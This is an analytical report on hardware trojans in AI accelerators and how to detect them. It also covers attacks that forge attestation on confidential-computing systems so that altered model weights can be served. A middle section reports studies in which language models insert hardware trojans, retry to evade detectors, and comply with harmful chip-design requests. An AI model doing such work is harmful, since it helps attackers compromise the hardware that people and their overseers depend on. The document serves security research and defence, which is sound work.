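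Adding noise slows an attack but doesn't prevent it. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs about four times as many traces, which may be enough to protect a single short conversation but not weights that stay the same for months. In Gu and colleagues' test, two other busy workloads cut the speed of the channel between partitions from 1,570 to 770 bits per second. A customer could create that noise by running a second workload in another partition, but would have to pay for that partition. Putting the extra memory operations into the main program would avoid that expense but slow the program considerably.

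The results on the network are weaker still. *Whisper Leak* tested random padding, which varies packet sizes, and packet injection, which adds fake packets. The table shows how well a classifier recognised the target topic, with 100% as a perfect score.

| Defence | Model | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |
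| Random padding | GPT-4o mini from Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |

Constant-time design removes differences in timing instead of hiding them. Accelerators already do much of this, because most of their operations take a fixed number of clock ticks regardless of the values involved, but the length of a language model's answer still varies. To hide lengths between 30 and 100 tokens, a service would have to generate 100 every time, which is more than three times the work the shortest answers need. Sending tokens at fixed intervals takes less computation but makes users wait, which is why *Whisper Leak* prefers fake packets. Fixed timing also doesn't prevent leaks through power use or radiation, since multiplying by different weights can take the same time but use different amounts of power.

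Masking addresses that problem by splitting each secret number into random parts. A weight of 5 might be 173 − 168 in one calculation and 25 − 20 in the next. The chip multiplies the input by each part separately and then combines the results, so the power used for either part alone reveals nothing about the 5. *MaskedNet* presents the first neural network hardware designed to protect against power measurements. Doubling the multiplications would require much more circuitry or time in an accelerator, which already uses most of its circuitry for multiplication. The chip also needs a steady supply of random numbers.

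The easiest step is to stop giving users the measurements. Fu and colleagues found that a program confined to a small partition of their A100 could still read the power use of the whole card. After an earlier attack, Nvidia had already recommended disabling such readings on partitioned cards. Customers then lose some information about their own energy use, but an outsider has to find another signal. Cloud services can also stop sharing stored prompt results between customers, although they then have to repeat some computation.

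These measures only partly protect against a trojan's signals. Shielding and restricting access to power readings remove some of the ways to receive the signals, and noise slows transmission. Constant-time design and masking don't stop the trojan, because they hide the accidental effects of normal calculations, and a trojan can create its own signal.

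## Searching a chip for malicious circuits

Anyone who finds a trojan's circuit no longer has to guess its trigger or block its signals. The difficulty of the search depends mostly on what the searcher can examine. Design tools turn a chip's source code into a netlist, which lists every gate and connection, and then into a layout, which gives the foundry the exact shapes to make. A chip company has the source, the netlist, the layout and the finished chips, while a company that buys GPUs usually has only the chips.

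### Reading the design

A reviewer with the source code can look for logic that serves no purpose. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried this with an assistant that combines a language model with chip-design tools. They gave it one block of an encryption circuit containing a trojan, which leaked the secret key through a status light when three particular bytes arrived in a row. The tools found seven flip-flops that the block didn't need, and the assistant wrote a test that triggered the leak in simulation.

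It then used formal verification, in which a program searches all possible inputs over a set number of clock cycles for one that breaks a stated rule. The rule was that the light must stay off, and the program found an input that turned it on. This method doesn't depend on luck, but someone has to think of the right rule. Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) add in *TrojanWhisper* that large designs have too many possible internal states for formal verification to cover. The example was also easy, since one of the surplus flip-flops was named "trojan_armed".

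The study closest to AI hardware is *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). It used language models to plan and write security tests for one module of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published, but it did not search for trojans. The module receives configuration commands and passes them to other parts of the chip. It passed on 30 of 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other command had an address that belonged to no part of the chip. An honest designer may leave the permission check to the surrounding system, so the result does not show a trojan or prove that the module has a usable flaw.

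Researchers can measure detection rates with larger test sets. For *TrojanLoC* (2025), Xiao, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add trojans to about 4,000 small designs. They then trained classifiers on the numbers that a language model specialised in hardware code produces from each design. The classifiers found about 99% of the trojans in the test set, but the published precision implies that they also flagged roughly 4% to 8% of the clean modules.

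That false alarm rate would be a bigger problem in practice, because about 80% of the test modules had a trojan and almost no module in a real chip would. In a chip with 10,000 modules and one trojan, a 4% rate would produce about 400 false alarms. Xiao and colleagues narrow the search by ranking individual lines of code, and the trojan's lines consistently ranked in the top 3% to 5%. But GPT-4.1 wrote every trojan in the set, so the classifiers may do worse on trojans from other sources.

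A company that licenses a circuit block may receive only the netlist. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a program that searches netlists for structures left by ten known types of trojan, such as a long chain of flip-flops connected to a secret key. On netlists from a 2025 contest run by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, the program found every trojan and wrongly flagged one clean netlist, while the contest's top five teams correctly identified only 70% of the clean ones. The program needs no reference chip, but someone has to write a rule for each type of trojan, and none of the ten types replaces a neural network's weights.

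| Study | What the tool reads | Test set | Trojans found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Source code | 4,407 modules, about 80% with trojans | About 99% | Roughly 4–8% of clean modules |
| Nader Tehrani and colleagues | Netlist | 60 netlists, 40 with trojans | 40 of 40 | 1 of 20 |
| Saha and colleagues | Source code | One block with a trojan | 1 of 1 | No clean block in the example |
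| Hasan and colleagues | Source code | One accelerator module | Did not search | Not applicable |

Data-centre accelerators usually combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Knechtel and colleagues note that language-model tools for securing such systems are still missing.

### Language models that write trojans

Attackers can use language models too. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could insert trojans into the source code of a memory, an encryption circuit, a serial port and a processor. Each model tried four types of trojan in each design, making 64 runs. If a detector caught the trojan or the altered design failed its tests, the model received a report and tried again, with up to four attempts to evade the detector. In 36% of the runs, the model produced a working trojan that the detector missed, up from 12.5% after one attempt.

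Sreekumar and colleagues count the other 64% as detected, which overstates the detector's performance because that figure includes the runs, about 40% of the total, in which the altered design did not compile or did not work properly. The detector missed about 60% of the trojans that worked, including 11 of the 12 from Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model. The detector needs the source code, and the researchers give no false alarm rate.

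Some models refuse this kind of work. Sreekumar and colleagues chose GPT-4 because GPT-5 would not insert trojans, although *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) did use GPT-5 to insert them. *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with harmful hardware requests worded as routine engineering, and the models' compliance rates ranged from under 10% to 100%. A language model reduces the time and skill an attacker needs, but the attacker still needs access to the design files.

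### Why tests rarely hit the trigger

Functional testing requires only a working chip and a list of correct outputs. The tester supplies inputs and compares the chip's outputs with the list. Factories use such tests to find manufacturing defects, and a well-chosen set of inputs finds most of them. A trojan is much harder to find this way because its designer picks the inputs that activate it.

Suppose a trojan acts only when 64 particular wires carry one exact pattern of 0s and 1s. There are 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests per second, trying all of them would take

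2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years.

A million chips working in parallel could try every possible 64-bit trigger in about five hours. If the attacker used a 128-bit trigger instead, the same chips would need about 10¹⁶ years. A trigger can also require several patterns in a fixed order, or wait for a counter to reach a large number.

Testers with the netlist can look for signals that almost never change and work out which inputs would change several of them together. This helps against triggers that rely on rare signals, but not against those Amgain and colleagues used, which compare ordinary activations. Random testing is much less effective. Thangellamudi and colleagues ran large-scale random simulations of their altered designs and set off none of the trojans, although each one worked when they supplied its trigger.

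### A trigger made of electric charge

In 2016, Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan described A2, a trojan triggered by stored electric charge rather than a logic pattern. Each time a chosen wire switches, a capacitor in the trojan gains a little charge, which then leaks away. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the charge passes a threshold and the trojan changes a stored bit.

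In a hypothetical example, a wire adds one unit of charge each time it switches, 10% of the charge leaks away every clock cycle, and the threshold is eight units. A wire that switches every cycle reaches the threshold after 16 cycles, but one that switches every tenth cycle never raises the charge above 1.6 units.

Yang and colleagues built A2 into an open-source processor and had the chip made. A program that repeated an unusual series of ordinary instructions could trigger the trojan and gain full control of the processor, while the normal programs they ran never triggered it. The added circuit can be as small as a single logic gate. A foundry can put it in unused space after the designers have finished, so reading the source code wouldn't reveal it. A standard logic simulation wouldn't reveal it either, because it treats each wire as 0 or 1 and doesn't model stored charge.

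A2 is a switch and can't recognise a sticker or a word by itself. An attacker could use a similar switch to turn on a larger trojan in an accelerator, but that trojan would still need its own circuits to change the model's answers.

### Faulty chips that pass their tests

Functional testing misses some faults even when nobody is trying to hide them. Some processors pass their tests and then give wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines.

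The faults can affect some calculations and not others. Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156 but got many similar calculations right. In 2023, Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined more than a million processors at Alibaba and found such faults in about 3.6 of every 10,000.

AI chips also have these faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. The true number of wrong results was probably higher, because this count includes only errors that interrupted training.

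A trojan designed to avoid the tests should be more likely to pass them than a random defect. An operator could also mistake a strange answer caused by a trojan for a random fault. Comparing the chip with a second one of the same model helps investigators tell the two apart. A random fault usually affects only one chip, so the second gives the right answer. If the trojan is in the design, both chips have it and give the same wrong answer.

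### Comparing a chip with a reference chip

Physical measurement can reveal a trojan that never activates during the test, because its circuits still draw some current and slow the signals on the wires they connect to. The defender runs the same inputs on the suspect chip and on a reference chip known to be free of tampering, then compares their power use, delay or radiation.

Two honest chips never match exactly, because tiny differences in manufacturing make some transistors faster or leakier than others. The power that a defender measures is therefore

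p = p₀ + v + τ + noise

where p₀ is the average for an honest chip of that model, v is this chip's own deviation from the average, and τ is the extra power that the trojan uses. Repeating the measurement averages out the noise, but v stays the same and hides τ.

Suppose honest chips use 100 watts on average, with a standard deviation s of 5 watts, and the trojan adds 0.01 watts. The defender could average over n suspect chips and n reference chips, which leaves an uncertainty of s√(2/n) in the difference. For τ to be three times that uncertainty, n has to be

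18 · (s/τ)² = 4.5 million chips of each kind.

Defenders have better options than measuring total power. One is to run only a small region of the chip at a time, which reduces the variation that could mask a trojan. Another, used by Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), is to compare a chip's current with its speed. Faster chips tend to draw more current, so one that draws extra current without being faster is worth examining further.

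Even so, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the method can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the design. The traffic-sign trojan, which added 0.24% to a small accelerator, would be large enough to detect. But Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so a trojan in it would need at least 8 million to be detectable, far more than the same attack requires.

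The comparison also requires a clean chip. If the designer or the supplier of a circuit block put the trojan in the design, every chip of that model has it, and the supposedly clean chip gives the same readings as the suspect one.

### Photographing the circuit

A laboratory can grind and etch away the back of a chip and photograph its lowest layer with an electron microscope. The images show the standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logic function. Software then checks whether every cell looks like the one the layout puts in that position.

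The best-known test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled from 90 down to 28 nanometres. A red team of researchers made ten changes for each chip, adding four cells and replacing six, and a blue team had to find them without knowing where they were. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layout files after the chips were made, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout as a dishonest foundry would.

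The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms. All three misses were replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues later used a new method to search the same images for replaced cells. It compares the positions of the small vertical connections in each cell. The table shows the results of both methods on replaced cells.

| Generation | Cells on chip | Found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Found, new method | False alarms, new method |
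|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright spots in the images for connections. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons. Cleaner images would also help, because dust and other debris caused 161 of the original false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells.

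The results are encouraging for detecting the AI trojans described in earlier sections, because a foundry would have to add cells to build the extra memory or comparison circuits those trojans need. The blue team found all 16 added cells, even in the 28-nanometre chip. But this comparison also misses a trojan that was already in the layout.

Size is a serious obstacle for data-centre chips. The microscope took about 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope would need around three and a half years at that speed. The H100's much finer details would make it slower still. Several microscopes could share the work, but people would still have to review the false alarms, about 6,200 for every 100 million cells at the new method's 28-nanometre rate.

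### Changes that a photograph can miss

The red team picked its changes at random, while a real attacker would look for cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all the cells of equal width in each chip's library, the set of standard cells its designers could use. All four libraries had pairs of cells that do different things but look almost the same. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs had connections in matching positions. Most of the similar pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

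To find out what an attacker could do with such pairs, they altered the layout of a small processor. Two swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered version, and its flaw would be easy to notice because it is always active. A hidden trigger would take many more swaps. Swapping existing cells also adds no memory, so this technique alone couldn't store replacement weights.

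Designers can avoid the problem by leaving the confusing cells out of the chip. In the 28-nanometre processor, this increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and slowed the circuit by 0.047%. Few other protections against a dishonest foundry add so little overhead. The foundry could still insert the omitted cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell in the design.

Another attack leaves the circuit's visible shapes unchanged. A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, atoms that the foundry adds to the silicon in tiny amounts. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in 2013 that putting the wrong kind of dopant in a few transistors can fix a gate's output at 0 or 1 while its wiring looks normal.

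"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" shows how changing the doping of some transistors could weaken the design of a random number generator in Intel processors, which supplies numbers for encryption keys. An attacker could cut the number of possible values from 2¹²⁸ to about 2³², or 4.3 billion, which a computer can search quickly. The output would still pass the chip's built-in test and standard tests of randomness.

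A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues used an electron microscope to make this kind of change visible. They removed the layers of a test chip down to the contacts that touch the transistors, then scanned it. Areas with different dopants charge differently under the beam, so they appear brighter or darker. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* puts the cost of imaging this layer at 16 times that of a metal layer and describes the search as extremely difficult on large modern chips. A defender can check a suspicious part of a chip for wrong dopants, but checking the whole chip is much less practical.

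### Looking inside without removing layers

X-rays can produce a three-dimensional image of a chip's wiring without grinding its layers away. Dorschel and colleagues explain that the sharpest methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, while more accessible equipment can't resolve details as small.

Imaging resolution is now good enough for modern chips, at least in small samples. In 2024, Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre-generation processor and resolved details of about 4 nanometres. But they first had to cut out a pillar a few micrometres wide, which destroyed the chip. Scanning a whole accelerator at that resolution would be a far larger job.

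Infrared light passes through silicon and is much cheaper to use. An infrared camera pointed at the back of a bare chip can show the outlines of its main blocks, which may be enough to expose a counterfeit, but it can't show individual cells in a modern chip. Researchers can also aim a laser at the back of a running chip and map which spots switch in time with the clock. A trojan's extra flip-flops could show up on that map even if the trojan never activated.

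### What a destroyed sample proves

Because the most detailed inspections destroy the chip, a laboratory can examine only a few and has to draw conclusions about the rest. If a fraction q of the chips has a trojan and the laboratory examines n chips at random, the probability that it picks only clean ones is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

When the attacker has altered the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, q is normally 1 because every chip made from those masks has the trojan. One sample is then enough, if the images are clear enough to show the trojan. This is probably the most likely case for a large accelerator, because a set of masks costs millions of dollars and a second, secret set would be hard to explain.

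Sampling is much weaker against someone who swaps a few chips during packaging or shipping. If 1% of the chips are bad, the laboratory has to destroy 299 to have a 95% chance of including a bad one in the sample. If the attacker has replaced a single chip in a batch of 10,000, destroying 100 gives only a 1% chance of finding it.

In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed measuring a few chips before taking them apart for inspection. If the inspection finds nothing wrong, the measurements become the reference for checking the rest of the batch. The buyer also needs evidence that the chip in a particular server came from that batch.

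## Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

A digital signature can prove where a chip came from. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A buyer can later have the chip sign a random number, and only a chip with the right secret key can produce a valid signature. This links a chip in a server to the maker's records, but only from the moment the maker installed the key. If someone swapped the chip before then, the maker would have installed a genuine key in the substitute.

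The same key also supports checks on the software that the chip runs.

### From a fixed key to a signed report

Secure boot prevents a machine from starting with altered firmware. The processor first runs a small, unchangeable program that the maker built into its circuits. The chip also stores a fingerprint of the maker's public key. The built-in program reads the first piece of firmware, checks its signature and stops if the signature is wrong. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. Secure boot doesn't help if the maker signed firmware that has a security flaw, or if an attacker stole the signing key.

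The machine also records what it loads. Before it runs piece number k, it computes

Mₖ = H(Mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(codeₖ))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values together. Software can add to this record but can't overwrite it, so the final value M, called the measurement, depends on every piece of code and on the order in which the pieces loaded.

Attestation lets a remote user check the machine. The user sends it a random number n, and the chip returns a report R = (M, v, n) signed with its secret key, where v lists the firmware versions and n shows that the report isn't an old one. The user then checks the signature against the maker's certificate and looks up M in a list of approved values.

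### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that someone with the device's key signed those values after receiving n. The user has to assume that the key never left the chip, that the measurement is accurate, that the machine that signed the report is the one receiving the data, and that the chip's circuits match their design.

The measurement doesn't cover the chip's circuits, because H takes only code as its input. An honest chip h and a trojaned chip h′ produce the same M when they load the same firmware, and both sign it with genuine keys. The measurement can also cover the model file, so the user can check which weights the machine loaded, but not which weights the chip multiplied. The traffic-sign trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built would pass attestation, because its circuit was already in the chip when the maker installed the key, and its replacement weights sit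 in memory that the measurement doesn't cover.

Secure boot would make one step of that attack harder. A device that accepted only signed files would have rejected the altered FPGA configuration that carried the replacement weights, but a hidden programming channel would bypass that check.

### Encrypted memory on processors and GPUs

Attestation describes a machine mainly as it was at start-up. Confidential computing is meant to protect a program while it runs, even from the company that owns the server. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip and blocks the server's operating system from reading or changing that memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. If the protection works, an intruder who controls the server's operating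 system can't change model weights stored in the protected memory.

Language models run mostly on GPUs, so Nvidia extended this protection to its H100 and later data-centre chips. The GPU has its own device key and signs its own report. The protected virtual machine checks that report, agrees on a temporary key with the GPU and encrypts the data that passes between them. The H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory, which sits inside the chip package, where an attacker can't easily reach the wiring.

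The user therefore needs two valid reports, one for the processor and one for the GPU. Intel (2026) advertises a newer feature, TDX Connect, as end-to-end protection for AI workloads, but that protection still depends on the security of TDX on the processor.

### Circuit boards between the processor and its memory

Processors encrypt memory in a way that makes some attacks surprisingly cheap. The encrypted value C depends on the chip's key K, the memory address a and the data P:

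C = E(K, a, P)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext C is the same both times. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value at that address repeats. The processor also can't detect whether C is the latest value written there, because an old ciphertext decrypts just as well as a new one.

Attackers exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The table compares four such attacks. The first two prices come from Keysight (2025) and the others from the researchers who built the boards.

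| Attack | Disclosed | Memory type | Equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from a SEV-SNP virtual machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Control of TDX memory; a forged measurement |

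WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can reveal a secret key. To sign a message, the processor splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table. The attacker knows the entries and records how each one looks when encrypted. When the processor fetches an entry, the attacker recognises it and learns that piece of the secret number.

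An earlier study estimated that such equipment costs about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the operating system to steer the right data through the one memory module being observed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes.

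Battering RAM changes the traffic as well as observing it. After the machine has started and finished its checks, the board makes two addresses point to the same memory cells. The attacker can then read or replace encrypted data through the second address. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, suggests that maintenance staff or a government agency could get the access needed, and that the attack leaves no trace.

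DDR5 memory made that trick impractical, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which makes the memory discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old encrypted value stays in place, and the processor later accepts it as current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to gain control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and not only read its data.

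DDRop shows how an attestation report can be false even when the signing key is safe. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like, then overwrites its measurement with that of an approved one. The chip signs the false measurement with its genuine key. A customer who checked the report and sent a model to this machine would not know that the attacker could change the weights before using them.

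The attacker can also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven works is over 99%. The attacker then restores the original data, and the victim's attestation status doesn't change.

### How a broken processor undermines GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to forge the processor's report, then presented a genuine Nvidia GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own machine. Their workload passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection, and they did not have to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. One of the applications they attacked was a front end for a language model.

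The processor's and GPU's attestation reports can both have valid signatures without describing the same machine. The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, and the user relies on the processor's report to show that the data goes to that GPU. An attacker with a trusted Intel key can sign false processor reports on any computer, including one that doesn't support confidential computing. Replacing the GPU's protections wouldn't prevent this.

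A malicious operator could use the same method to serve an altered model. The customer would see an approved measurement and a genuine GPU certificate, while an ordinary computer ran whatever weights the operator chose. This attack needs no malicious circuit. Because the operator controls all the weights, the altered model could do anything from giving a fixed response to pursuing a much broader aim.

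### Attacks that need no circuit board

Some attacks disclosed in 2026 didn't require opening the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how to redirect the messages that AMD's built-in security processor sends to memory while setting up SEV-SNP. The messages go to a device the attacker controls, so the security processor detects no error but never sets up important protections. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge a valid attestation report.

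To fix this flaw, AMD issued new SEV-SNP firmware dated August 12 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A flaw in an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, may be harder to repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes software attacks that run code on the chip's security processor and extract the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD makes these keys depend on the firmware version so that a customer can reject a machine with outdated firmware. An attacker with the seed could presumably derive the key for a newer version and make an outdated machine look fully patched.

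An attestation report can also be genuine and still mislead the user about where their data goes. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can show the user a legitimate server's report and divert the connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

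### What Intel and AMD say about physical access

Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption provides no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. It kept the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* rules one out for the kind of address trick used in Battering RAM.

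AMD sometimes goes further than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that needs physical access. The attack ran code on the security processor, a flaw that firmware could fix. Chuang and colleagues report, however, that Intel can't change the memory encryption on its existing processors through an update.

Intel recommended an optional setting, cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM. The setting stops an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but DDRop shows that it doesn't stop them from forging the measurement of their own machine.

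The companies' position on physical attacks is consistent, but it fits poorly with how people use the products. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three chipmakers give assurances that hold even when an attacker has completely taken over the server's operating system. But customers often want protection from the server's owner, who can open the case, so exempting physical attacks leaves them relying on the owner.

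### Counters, guarded buildings and approved chips

A better form of memory encryption would include a counter n that changes with every write:

C = E(K, a, n, P)

The same data would then look different each time it was written. If the processor also kept track of the latest n, it could reject an old value. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and so resisted this kind of attack.

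Intel gave that up to protect much more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A simple design with an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would need 125 gigabytes of counters for a terabyte, and the processor would have to protect those too. Smaller counters take up less memory, but checking them still adds memory traffic.

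Some new chips do use counters. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2, a programmable chip, combines them with encryption to block replayed data. AMD also offers the chip with memory inside the package, which would remove the slot where an interposer fits.

Customers can check the location of servers already in use. *TEE Anchor* notes that a guarded data centre makes it harder to install an interposer. Chuang and colleagues say that operators have begun to verify that a processor is in a secure cloud building, or to accept only specific processors they know are there. Intel suggests that owners use each machine's certificate to identify it. A list of approved processors also makes a stolen key less useful, because a key from an unlisted processor would fail. But a dishonest insider could still reach an approved machine, and De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone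 could install an interposer or swap in a modified memory module during shipping.

### Packages that detect tampering

Tamper-resistant packaging protects the chip itself. Attackers with laboratory equipment often attack a chip through its back. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, AMD acknowledges such an attack on its older 7-Series FPGAs and recommends enclosures that reveal or react to tampering.

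A chip can also check its own package for tampering. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) built a circuit into an AMD chip's programmable logic to measure impedance, or how much the chip's power connections resist a changing current. The circuit detected the steps needed to expose the chip's back from changes in impedance, even at different temperatures.

On November 12, 2026, AMD announced a product with stronger physical protection. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a reprint of the company's press release, describes a second piece of silicon covering the entire back of the main one. Its sensors detect physical attacks, and the device won't start if someone has removed or damaged the cover. The product range also has improved detectors for voltage glitches.

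The protection covers three devices in AMD's Versal AI Edge Gen 2 family, the 2VE3358TR, 2VE3558TR and 2VE3858TR. The family combines processors, AI circuits and programmable logic for uses such as defence and industrial equipment. The announcement doesn't cover AMD's data-centre GPUs or its EPYC processors. AMD expects to ship samples of the three devices in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

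Such a cover would make it harder to extract keys or alter a finished chip, but it would do nothing about a trojan already in the main silicon. It might protect the trojan by blocking the laser scans that defenders use to find extra flip-flops. A buyer who wanted to run those scans would need samples without the cover and some assurance that their main silicon was the same as in the covered chips.

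### Open designs for the root of trust

Secure boot and attestation both depend on the root of trust, the circuit that stores the key and checks the first piece of firmware. Chipmakers have usually kept its design secret. In 2019, Google and several partners started OpenTitan to develop a root of trust that anyone can inspect, originally as a separate security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design that chipmakers can build into larger processors and accelerators.

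Publishing the design lets outside researchers look for bugs, hidden commands and surplus logic with the methods that work on source code. It also makes a trojan harder for a supplier to hide in the official version. But outsiders can't easily check that the finished silicon matches the source code, because that requires the layout, which usually includes a foundry's confidential cell designs.

The root of trust is also a tiny part of an accelerator. A chip could have an uncompromised Caliptra block that measured all its firmware correctly and still have a trojan in the circuits that multiply the weights. An open root of trust makes the signed report more credible, but the report covers only the code.

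### Security levels for AI data centres

The US research organisation RAND (2024) published the best-known security levels for companies that develop advanced AI. Its report defines five levels and compares them with five classes of attacker, ranked by resources and skill. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies.

The levels address only the theft or copying of a model's weights. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity also matters but leaves it outside the report. In a hardware supply chain, the main concern is therefore equipment that could leak weights. The levels would cover a trojan that sent the weights to an attacker, but not one that replaced 30 weights to make the model misread a road sign.

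Unauthorised copying and tampering call for different defences. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. A company could limit how much data can leave the building. Tampering needs far less data, about 1,200 bits for the traffic-sign trojan, and the data travels inward, so a limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop it. A trojan that was complete when it left the factory might not need to receive any data.

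RAND also aims its measures at AI companies, which can guard their buildings and restrict access to their servers but seldom control how a foundry makes their chips. A security level that covers tampering would have to bind suppliers too. It could require them to register each chip's key under supervision, keep sealed samples from every batch for inspection, and record who handled the chips and memory modules until they reached the server. These records would help expose a chip swapped in transit, but not a trojan in the approved design.

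## Checking a chip's results without trusting the chip

An owner who only wants correct answers doesn't have to find a trojan in the chip's design. Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it, so a small trusted machine can check the results of a large untrusted one. This is the best reply to the claim that software can't protect against tampered hardware. The checking program still has to run on a trusted machine, but that machine can be slow and simple.

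### A random test for matrix multiplication

Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers such as a layer's weights. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose a chip receives matrices A and B and returns C, which should equal AB. The checker makes a list r of random 0s and 1s and tests whether

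A(Br) = Cr.

The checker multiplies B by r, which gives another list, and then multiplies A by that list. It never multiplies two matrices together. If C is correct, the result always equals C times r.

In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns 51 instead of 50. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

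| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
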